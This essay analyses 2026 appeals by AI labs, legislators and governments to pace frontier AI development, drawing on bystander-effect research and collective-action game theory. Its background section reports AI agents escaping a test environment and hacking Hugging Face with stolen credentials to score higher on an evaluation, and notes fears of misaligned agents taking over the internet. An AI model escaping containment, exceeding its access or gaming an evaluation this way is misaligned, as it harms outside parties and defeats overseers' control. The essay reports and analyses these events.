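# Why powerful actors call on others to act, and how AI governance can assign responsibility

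## Who has asked whom to act on AI risk

AI risk usually means the large-scale harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do, either because people misuse it for cyberattacks and biological weapons or because its developers lose control of it. During 2026, the companies building the most capable AI models published a series of statements asking governments and one another to help slow AI development. Over the same months, American state legislators and the Speaker of the House of Representatives asked the companies to take the lead, and the British prime minister asked other nations to act. By December, almost every party involved had publicly asked another to deal with the problem.

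Requests like these, and attempts to explain them, are older than AI. Psychologists have studied why bystanders hold back from helping, economists have studied why groups fail to supply what every member wants, and philosophers have studied what any one party is obliged to do when many could act.

An *appeal* is a public statement, such as an open letter, essay or declaration, that asks others or everyone to act. A *powerful actor* is a lab, funder, company or state whose own decision could measurably change the outcome, which excludes nearly everyone who reads an open letter. A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable AI models. The most relevant here are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

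### What led to the appeals

In March 2023, a group that included Elon Musk called for a six-month pause in AI development. The people running the leading labs did not sign that letter, but TIME reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a second one that May. It was a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a "global priority", without specifying whose priority it should be.

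Two things turned general warnings into requests about the speed of AI development. One was the prospect of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that people still chose most of the research directions, so Claude was not yet developing its successors on its own.

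The other was a break-in that OpenAI revealed on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its model training.

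### The labs ask, June and July

Anthropic's call came before the break-in, on 4 June, and was more modest than many summaries suggest. The company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. It said this would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control in at least one respect, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

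Anthropic "expected" that it would slow or pause if the means of checking existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It conceded that a pause by one lab was "achievable immediately", but said this would accomplish much less because it would only change who was in front. Anthropic committed to researching verification and holding conversations with policymakers, researchers and other companies.

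Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarised Anthropic's post as a call on the major labs to slow down or pause, which overstates its request for a joint mechanism. The paper's account of the reception is more reliable. The White House offered no support, the other labs kept releasing models, and Anthropic itself released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the post. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had published its own policy blueprint on 2 June, within a week of the post. It argued that the pace of AI development should be decided by elected governments rather than any single company.

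On 28 July, employees of the labs published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter a few paragraphs long. The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to create the technical and institutional "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for a pause or for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the ability to have one later, with a third party to back it.

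A first-day copy of the letter in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the count was 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories are a small share of staff, about 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operation, based on rough LinkedIn headcounts cited in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi). The letter's weight comes from who signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

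The letter is also hard to read as a message from staff to management, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within a day or so, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reported. In effect, two of the companies that could slow their own work were asking a government to build the means of slowing everyone's. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

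The signatories gave as their reason that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One OpenAI signatory, Vie McCoy, praised the letter for asking government to do what the labs cannot do by themselves. The newsletter writer thezvi defended the narrow wording as a tactic, since people who disagree about whether it is time to slow down can still agree to prepare for a slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was "softpedaling". He welcomed its admission that society might have to buy time, but objected sharply to the words "To realize AI's potential", which in his view treat a technology that could wipe people out as a good thing that needs some extra care. The narrow wording did win signatures, but the letter asks nothing of the signatories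 themselves, so none of them could fail to do what it asks.

Not everyone in the industry wanted restraint. Four days earlier, 235 companies had signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and OpenAI later signed it too. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) also lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who argued on the day of the pacing letter that spreading powerful AI widely would guard against control by a few companies and governments.

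### Legislators, labs and the White House in September

On 3 September, the state legislators who were lead sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California in turn asked the labs to act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all the labs to immediately set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". They said the framework would not replace action by states, Congress or international bodies. They were asking the labs because AI was likely to move faster than "the current speed of government action".

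In the July letter, the labs' staff had asked government to act because competition limited what the labs could do. Five weeks later, lawmakers asked the labs to act, citing procedural limits on their own ability to do so. Both sides may well have described their constraints accurately. The lawmakers' request is more exact because it has a named addressee, a product and a time ("immediately"), but it includes no consequence for a lab that ignores it.

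The following week, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". All three remarks appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

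On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not call for a halt to training. He had thought little of the 2023 call for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Faster self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in changed his mind. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He held that every frontier company should behave as if the July incident had happened to it.

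His plan has three steps, each with a different addressee:

- Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone, and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
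- The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

Altman replied the same day, agreeing on the need to pace the frontier and saying of the embedded evaluators that "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk also declared agreement, and Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that three rival chief executives publicly favoured a slowdown. Of the two replies, only Altman's included something his own company would do, and he gave no date for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police it, especially under the guidance of the company then winning.

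On Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei asked for government backing, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he wanted to keep the American lead over China, though he allowed that "we can put guardrails". Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium the same day, telling CNN that an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI would lose the race to China and that he would rather see the technology companies take the lead in making AI safer. Duster (2026) reported both replies in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, along with presidential adviser David Sacks's retort that the labs should stop pretending they needed permission.

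### The statements of 30 November

A White House accord of voluntary commitments followed at the end of September. Two months later, the heads of the three leading labs spoke again, within hours of one another. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presents their statements together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to legislators. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could gain the authority to block training or release. He also described some of Anthropic's own steps, including a delay of at least six weeks to its next training run. He wanted the law to compel everyone else, writing that "the only way to ensure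 universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked their competitors to accept limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their next sentence: "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." The same post describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished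 there were someone who could do something about it.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to come together urgently behind the principle that humans always retain control of AI, according to the summary that accompanies the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call the same day and said he looked forward to working with governments to get the balance right, but his endorsement included no commitment by DeepMind. Burnham also assigned tasks to his own government. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) that he had told the UK's AI Security Institute to draft new international standards with industry, would chair a cabinet committee on AI himself, and would put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain presides over the G20 in 2027.

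VandeHei and Allen wrote that, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new statutes and "no real enforcement".

### Cause, blame and duty

The state legislators wrote that the labs have a "moral responsibility" to deal with challenges they have "set in motion". That wording mixes ideas that are easier to judge separately. Being responsible for something can mean having caused it, being to blame for it, or having a duty to do something about it now.

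Suppose a car's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a cyclist. The driver caused the injury, but if a garage had certified the brakes that morning, many people would blame the garage and few would blame the driver. The driver, who is unhurt and has a phone, still has a duty to call an ambulance. So does a pedestrian who merely saw the crash. Duty concerns what someone should do next, so a person can have a duty without having caused what already happened or being to blame for it.

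The July break-in also raises separate questions of cause, blame and duty. OpenAI caused it in the sense that it built the agents and ran the test. How much blame it deserves depends on what precautions a careful developer would have taken, which reasonable people can dispute. Amodei's demand that every frontier company act as if the incident had been its own concerns only duty, because it applies to companies that had no part in the event.

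Separating the senses of responsibility also shows the limits of the labs' favourite excuse, "Competition forces us." A lab under real pressure from rivals may deserve less blame for moving fast than one that does so out of greed. But the pressure does not change what the lab caused, and whether it changes the lab's duty depends on what the lab is able to do.

### What it means to have the power to act

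Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so much of the dispute is about ability, and people on each side tend to mean different things by it. A lab can immediately stop its own training run but not a rival's, so whether it can lower the total danger depends on how the rival responds. When Anthropic says that a lone pause is achievable but accomplishes much less, it is claiming that it fully controls its own conduct but has little control over the result.

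A powerful actor is one that can measurably change an outcome, even if it cannot determine it. The labs meet this definition by their own account. Amodei wrote in November that the size of AI's risks depends largely on what its builders choose to do, as well as on the societies governing it, and that it is a mistake to think in terms of a fixed chance of disaster.

Actors can also hold power jointly that none of them holds alone. Grace (2026) made this point in April in *An easy coordination problem?*. She noted that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that AI poses a grave danger, and that they are rich, clever and well connected. She asked what exactly would stop the four of them from sitting down and agreeing to a mutual pause, and asked the same about approaching China's leader. Her post is short and mostly made up of questions, and it does not address competition law, which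 one OpenAI signatory of the July letter named as one of the obstacles. Still, it shifts the burden of proof to people who say that coordination is impossible, who should be able to identify the step at which it fails.

Governments have shown more concretely that they can restrain AI labs. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reported, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration had just done this when Trump and Johnson replied, so it could have slowed a frontier lab. They declined for a policy reason, the race with China.

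A pedestrian who comes across a crash has a duty to help only because help is needed and they can give it, and calling an ambulance may be all that duty requires. A lab's ordinary work adds to the danger, so the lab would have to stop doing something, and most moral thinking treats the duty not to endanger others as stricter than the duty to rescue them. The lab also knows its unreleased systems better than any government it might call on, and it earns money from that work. A lab that calls for help, however sincerely, is therefore still responsible for dealing with its own contribution to the danger.

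Amodei replies that Anthropic's founders believed the company could make the total risk lower than if it did not exist, by building carefully, publishing safety methods and getting competitors to imitate it. If they were right, a careful lab is more like a firefighter who lights a controlled burn than an arsonist, and the case for blaming it is much weaker. Its duty seems stronger, though, because a company that justifies its existence by the care it takes loses that justification if it stops taking care, even when its rivals take none.

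### Four views of why powerful actors appeal to others

There are four explanations for why such powerful actors ask others to use their power, and more than one can be true of the same signatory. The psychological explanation is that people's sense of duty weakens in groups, so each lab or government feels less bound to act because others could. Economists argue that no one can succeed alone, so a request for joint action simply describes the problem correctly. Critics such as Sacks suspect that appeals benefit their signers, either by improving their reputation or by leading to rules that burden smaller rivals more. Others defend the appeals on moral grounds, arguing that a party that can't finish the job by itself is right to appeal to those who can help.

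## First view: people do less when others could act

On the psychological explanation, a chief executive could sincerely fear AI, say so in public, and still do less about it than they would if nobody else could act. Social psychologists have studied this pattern in ordinary people since the 1960s. They call it the *bystander effect*: a person is less likely to help when others who could help are present.

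The research began after a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in a residential part of New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that at least 38 witnesses had watched without helping, and commentators blamed moral decay and the coldness of city life. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) questioned the story of the 38 witnesses and called it a modern parable, but they considered the experiments it prompted robust.

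### The seizure and the smoke

Darley and Latané, two psychologists in New York, suspected that the number of witnesses had held each of them back. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they put students alone in small rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter said he wouldn't be listening. The other voices were in fact recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. His microphone cut out about two minutes into that turn.

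What varied was how many other people the student believed could hear him.

| Other listeners the student believed in | Students who reported before the microphone cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually went for help. Of those who thought four others were also listening, 38% had still not left their rooms when the experiment ended after six minutes.

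The victim needs only one person to help. Darley and Latané calculated the chance that at least one of n listeners would report the emergency, which is 1 − (1 − P)^n if each acts independently with probability P. By the time the microphone cut out, that chance was about 85% with one, two or five listeners. A larger group mostly delays help. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped in about half of cases, while nobody in a group of five would have helped yet.

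This calculation is reassuring only because one report is enough. If the victim had needed all five listeners to leave their rooms, his chance of rescue would be about 0.3% on the same figures. In its June post, Anthropic said several labs would have to join a pause for it to be useful, which is closer to the case where everyone must act. The same reluctance to act could therefore matter much more among AI labs than it did for the seizure victim.

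Latané and Darley also published their smoke-filled room experiment in 1968. Male students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room through a wall vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. Only 10% did so when they sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. When three participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups. Students who didn't report the smoke coughed and waved it away, and some later said they had thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

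### Three reasons for holding back

EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists diffusion of responsibility, social influence and audience inhibition among the causes that Latané and Darley identified. These are easy to confuse, but each would need a different remedy.

*Diffusion of responsibility* means that each party feels less duty to act when others could act too. It happens even when the others are out of sight. The students on the intercom couldn't tell what anyone else was doing, so other people's calm could not have misled them. Believing that others were listening was enough to slow them down. Darley and Latané reasoned that a lone listener feels all the pressure to help, whereas five listeners share both the pressure and any blame for doing nothing. Each of the five can also suppose that "somebody else must be doing something."

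When Darley and Latané asked about this afterwards, the students said they had been aware of the other listeners but that it hadn't affected their behaviour. Yet students who believed others were listening had helped less often. If people can't detect this effect in themselves, a lab's leaders could honestly but wrongly deny that the presence of other labs and governments affects their decisions.

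The smoke experiment shows social influence. People who are unsure whether something is an emergency look at one another, and because each is trying to appear calm, each sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Open letters counter it fairly well. Before July 2026, a worried engineer at one lab might have wondered whether engineers at the others were worried too. Afterwards, that engineer could read more than a thousand signatures. But people also take cues from conduct. Anthropic released two new models five days after its June post, which could lead others to take the post's warning less seriously.

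Audience inhibition is the fear of being judged. The students on the intercom worried about overreacting and making fools of themselves, and about ruining the experiment by leaving their microphones. A lab would look foolish if it gave up months of progress for a danger that never arrived. If it continues alongside its rivals and they all turn out to be wrong, it looks less foolish because the others made the same mistake. The July signatories who stayed anonymous clearly worried about being identified, though they may have feared their employers more than ridicule.

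In the seizure study, Darley and Latané noticed that the students who never left their rooms were upset rather than apathetic. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and when the experimenter came in they asked whether the victim was all right. If anything, they seemed more upset than the students who had gone for help. Darley and Latané concluded that they were still torn about whether to help and hadn't decided against it. An executive who keeps expressing alarm while the training runs continue may likewise be sincere, even if they look like a hypocrite.

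### Where a lab could stall

Latané and Darley later broke helping down into five steps. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility, work out how to help, and then do it. A lab can stall at any of these steps, even after it has publicly declared AI dangerous.

A general warning doesn't help a lab notice a particular incident. In July, Hugging Face had contained the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

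The same gap between the general and the particular affects how people interpret danger. Someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and also believe that the next training run is fine. Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction but thought little of that year's call for a pause. He may have read the situation correctly, but signing a general warning reveals little about when the signatory would treat something as an emergency.

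Diffusion of responsibility takes effect at the step where people would accept responsibility, and a declaration can easily skip that step. The 2023 statement named nobody who should act, and the July letter named the US government but not its own signatories.

A lab that accepts responsibility may still not know how to help. For example, nobody has a tested way to confirm that a rival has stopped training. But a lab already knows how to delay its own next model or let in outside evaluators, and not knowing the best response is a poor reason to put off good ones like these.

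At the final step, the obstacle is cost. Altman has promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators but has given no date, which puts him somewhere between deciding and acting. The expense of giving outsiders access and slowing releases is enough to explain why a company might hesitate there, without any appeal to psychology.

People who call the labs bystanders tend to miss that helping in the seizure experiment meant walking down the corridor and telling the experimenter's assistant. Darley and Latané distinguished this kind of help, reporting an emergency to someone qualified to handle it, from direct intervention such as putting out a fire. An appeal to government is a report, so the labs that published appeals in 2026 did help by the standard of the original experiment, and the bystander effect would better describe a lab that kept quiet.

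The comparison becomes unfavorable to the labs after the request for help. The students were visibly relieved when the assistant in the corridor took over, but Trump and Johnson both declined to step in after Amodei asked for government backing. If the assistant had also declined, a student who went back to sit by the intercom could no longer have said that reporting was enough.

### How strong the effect is

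The seizure study was small, with 13 students each in two of its three main groups, but later research has mostly found an effect in the same direction. Barleben and O'Mahony's textbook chapter *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida. In 48 of the review's 56 comparisons, people helped more often when alone than in groups. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% of those in groups. Barleben and O'Mahony consider the effect robust, though more complicated than its discoverers thought.

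Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The average effect was g = −0.35, meaning that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. If you compared one person tested alone with another tested in company, the person tested alone would be more helpful roughly 60% of the time. The effect is real but far smaller than the famous drop from 85% to 31%, and we shouldn't expect it to explain most of what a particular person does.

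The effect also shrinks when the emergency is dangerous. In an earlier experiment, Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *The unresponsive bystander*, had participants watch a man become violent towards a woman, and recorded who went to help her. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, when the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants sitting alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%, so having company made almost no difference.

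Fischer's group offered two reasons. People recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and they will accept more risk to themselves because the victim would come to more harm without help. The group's 2011 review added that people can welcome other bystanders as physical support.

The effect seems to depend less on the size of the harm than on how plainly people can see it. So I don't think it should vanish for AI just because few dangers are supposed to be larger.

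A large brute is easy to recognize as an emergency, but informed people still disagree about whether AI is one. The July break-in was easier to recognize than a predicted danger, and labs responded to it more concretely. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Amodei cited the break-in as a reason for changing his mind.

*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, checks this view outside the laboratory using surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or comfort a victim. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1.

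Philpot and colleagues explicitly say that they did not test whether individuals help less in company, so their result does not refute the bystander effect. An average of 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people at a typical conflict did nothing even though the victim got help. As with the seizure, the result is reassuring where a few volunteers are enough, but much less so where one lab that refuses to hold back could undo the restraint of the others.

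The presence of others can even encourage people to act, depending on who the others are. Barleben and O'Mahony describe experiments by Mark Levine and colleagues in which Manchester United supporters came across a fallen jogger. Supporters who had just written about their team were more likely to help if he wore a United shirt than a Liverpool shirt or a plain one. When the experimenters got supporters to think of themselves as football fans in general, they helped a jogger in a Liverpool shirt just as readily. In another study, women said they would be more willing to intervene in an attack on a woman if they were among other women. If this carries over to AI, the presence of other employees should make people more willing to act if they think of themselves as members of one profession, but not if they think of themselves as Anthropic or OpenAI people. The July letter, which had signatories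 from four competing companies, at least gave them a reason to think of themselves as one profession.

### Leaders and open secrets

None of these people were in charge of anything, and evidence on people with power partly conflicts with the psychological view. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) made some participants leaders and others subordinates in a structured group task, then staged a choking fit. The subordinates generally failed to help, as earlier studies would predict, but the leaders were quite likely to help.

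The leaders had been put in charge of an experimental task unrelated to first aid, yet that role seems to have been enough to stop them waiting for somebody else to act. If that holds more widely, the people at the top of a lab should be less prone to diffusion of responsibility than their staff, at least over what happens inside the lab. But Amodei runs Anthropic, Altman runs OpenAI, and nobody is in charge of the frontier labs as a group. Among themselves, the chief executives are more like subordinates without a leader. The US government could lead them, but in September its leading figures declined to.

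Diffusion of responsibility still seems to hold quite well lower down in organisations. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) summarises three studies by Insiya Hussain, Subra Tangirala and their co-authors on why employees keep quiet about problems that all their colleagues know about. The researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. In each study, people were less willing to raise a problem with management if they thought others knew of it too. This held after the researchers statistically controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they expected it to make a difference.

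This setting is closer to an AI lab than a seizure heard over an intercom, because the employees had colleagues, careers and plenty of time. The finding also complicates the case for open letters. Publicity reduces pluralistic ignorance by showing everyone that the others are worried too. But once everyone knows about a problem, each person has more reason to assume that someone else will take it to the boss. A lab whose staff have all signed a letter about pacing could still have a rushed safety test that twenty people know about and nobody reports.

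### Labs are not strangers in a corridor

Several differences limit how much of this research applies to organisations:

- The students had six minutes, and most of those who acted did so within three. The leading labs have had since at least May 2023. Panic and indecision explain a delay of minutes much better than a delay of years, during which a company can commission studies and change its mind.
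- Walls kept the students from talking, and Darley and Latané thought that communication might have counteracted the diffusion. Chief executives can telephone one another, although competition law may restrict what they can agree.
- A student who left the room risked embarrassment, and none of the other listeners stood to gain from it. A lab that slows down may lose customers and researchers to the very companies that are standing by with it.
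- The students had not caused the seizure. A frontier lab adds to the danger through its ordinary work, so calling it a bystander is already rather generous.
- A student has only one mind to make up. A lab can give a named employee the job of responding and check whether they did it, though it also has more departments for a task to fall between.

The ground a lab could lose to competitors by acting matters most here, because it could also explain nearly everything that diffusion might explain. We can roughly tell the two explanations apart by looking at whether labs take steps that would lose them little ground. A lab held back only by competition should take those steps whatever other labs do, while a lab affected by diffusion should neglect some of them because it assumes that another lab or a government will act.

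The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators and research on verification, but made its largest request, a general slowdown, conditional on others, as a company worried about competition would. Competition is a weaker explanation for why Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call without adding any commitment by DeepMind, since a modest one would have barely weakened its competitive position. Diffusion of responsibility could explain the omission, but so could ordinary corporate caution. Diffusion probably better explains why small, useful jobs go undone inside and between labs than why no lab has stopped training, since what a lab would lose by stopping is a simpler explanation for that.

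## Second view: no one can solve it alone

Fear of losing ground to rivals can lead a lab's leaders to keep developing AI even if they see the danger clearly and feel fully responsible for it. According to the economic explanation, they appeal to others because they have concluded that acting is worthwhile only if others act too.

Economists call this a *collective-action problem*, in which everyone would gain if all acted, but each has a reason not to act alone. In the classic account, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people often won't band together to pursue a common interest, though political thinkers had tended to assume they would. The reason is that they want a *public good*, which benefits everyone in the group whether or not they helped provide it. For example, if the other labs make AI safe, a lab that contributed nothing benefits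 too.

### When one member will act alone

Olson made an exception that applies especially to powerful actors. Suppose a public good costs C to supply and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. That member profits from paying the full cost if F × V is greater than C. For example, if a tool for catching deceptive AI models would cost $100 million to build and be worth $1 billion to the industry, any lab that would get more than a tenth of the benefit would profit from building it, even if nobody else contributed.

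Olson called a group with such a member *privileged*. The opposite extreme is a *latent* group, where any member could withhold a contribution without noticeable effect, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Olson*. The millions of people who worry about AI are a latent group. Olson also described groups in between, which are small enough for everyone to notice a shirker but have no member who gains enough to act alone. He thought these groups might or might not succeed, and would need some organisation to do so.

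The frontier labs are clearly not a latent group in Olson's sense. For work that one lab can pay for and the others can copy, they look like a privileged group, so the labs can't use his theory to excuse leaving it undone. But no lab can bring about a general slowdown alone, however much it spends, because the other labs would have to slow down too.

Even a privileged group usually gets too little of what it wants. Its largest member stops contributing when its own share of the added benefit is no longer worth the effort, although the group as a whole would gain if it did more. The smaller members benefit from what the largest one provides.

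### Three games for two labs

Axios called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and many people use that name for any failure to cooperate. Two other games fit parts of the situation equally well, and they require different remedies. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is what Lab A gets and the second is what Lab B gets. Higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does best by racing while the other slows:

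| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A should therefore race whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. An appeal can't fix this, because A would still get more by racing even if it completely trusted B's promise to slow. An enforced penalty of 2 for racing would fix it, by making slowing the better choice for each lab whatever the other did.

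If labs face the same choice repeatedly, a truce can sometimes hold without a penalty. A lab that breaks the truce gains 1 immediately, but if its rival responds by racing in every later round, it loses 2 in each of them. With these payoffs, the truce holds if each lab values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But the labs would have to detect each other's cheating, and training runs are easy to hide. They would also have to expect later rounds. A company that thinks recursive self-improvement will soon give somebody a permanent lead has little reason to fear retaliation.

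In an *assurance game*, each lab prefers to slow if it can be sure that the other will:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will slow. Slowing is worth 4p to A on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better only if p is above two-thirds. Two labs that both want to slow will therefore race if each puts the other's chance of slowing at 60%. An appeal that raised both estimates to 70% would be enough to make them slow, without any law or penalty. This is the only one of the three games in which an appeal can work by itself.

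A's appeal may still fail here, because even if A intends to race, it gets 3 if B slows and only 2 if B doesn't. A would therefore make the same appeal whether or not it was sincere, so B has good reason to discount it. The labs need credible mutual promises, which they could get from inspections or from steps that would hurt a lab that didn't mean what it said.

Whether two labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on what they think winning is worth. In the first table, a lab that races alone gets 4. If it gets that only when nothing goes wrong, and gets nothing after a catastrophe, then a more than one in four chance of catastrophe makes racing alone worth less than 3 on average, and the temptation disappears. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Somebody who believes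 that has little reason to get there first. President Trump's statement "Whoever wins AI, wins" implies the opposite. A warning can therefore change which game the labs are playing if it changes what they believe about the danger. But if it persuades only one lab, that lab still faces a rival that will race regardless.

The third game is the *volunteer's dilemma*, in which one party's costly act is enough for everyone and each would rather somebody else paid for it. Suppose the labs need a reliable way to check that a training run has stopped, and either of them could develop and publish one:

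| | Lab B does the work | Lab B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A does the work** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Lab A waits** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |

The method is worth 4 to each lab and costs 1 to develop. If both labs promised to develop it, they would waste effort. Both already know that someone should develop it, so an appeal saying so doesn't help. They need to settle which lab will do it, and the remedy is to name one of them.

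None of these games requires malice, but the prisoner's dilemma does require the players to be fairly selfish. If Lab A gave B's payoff more than a third of the weight it gives its own, it would slow down regardless of what B did. The table also leaves out the public, who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Amodei's defence is that a careful lab in the race can lower the total risk. This would answer the objection if he is right about his rivals, but every lab can believe that it is the careful one.

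### Why more volunteers can mean less volunteering

Adding possible volunteers can make it more likely that no one comes forward. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) uses a game with perfectly rational players to model the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had found among bystanders.

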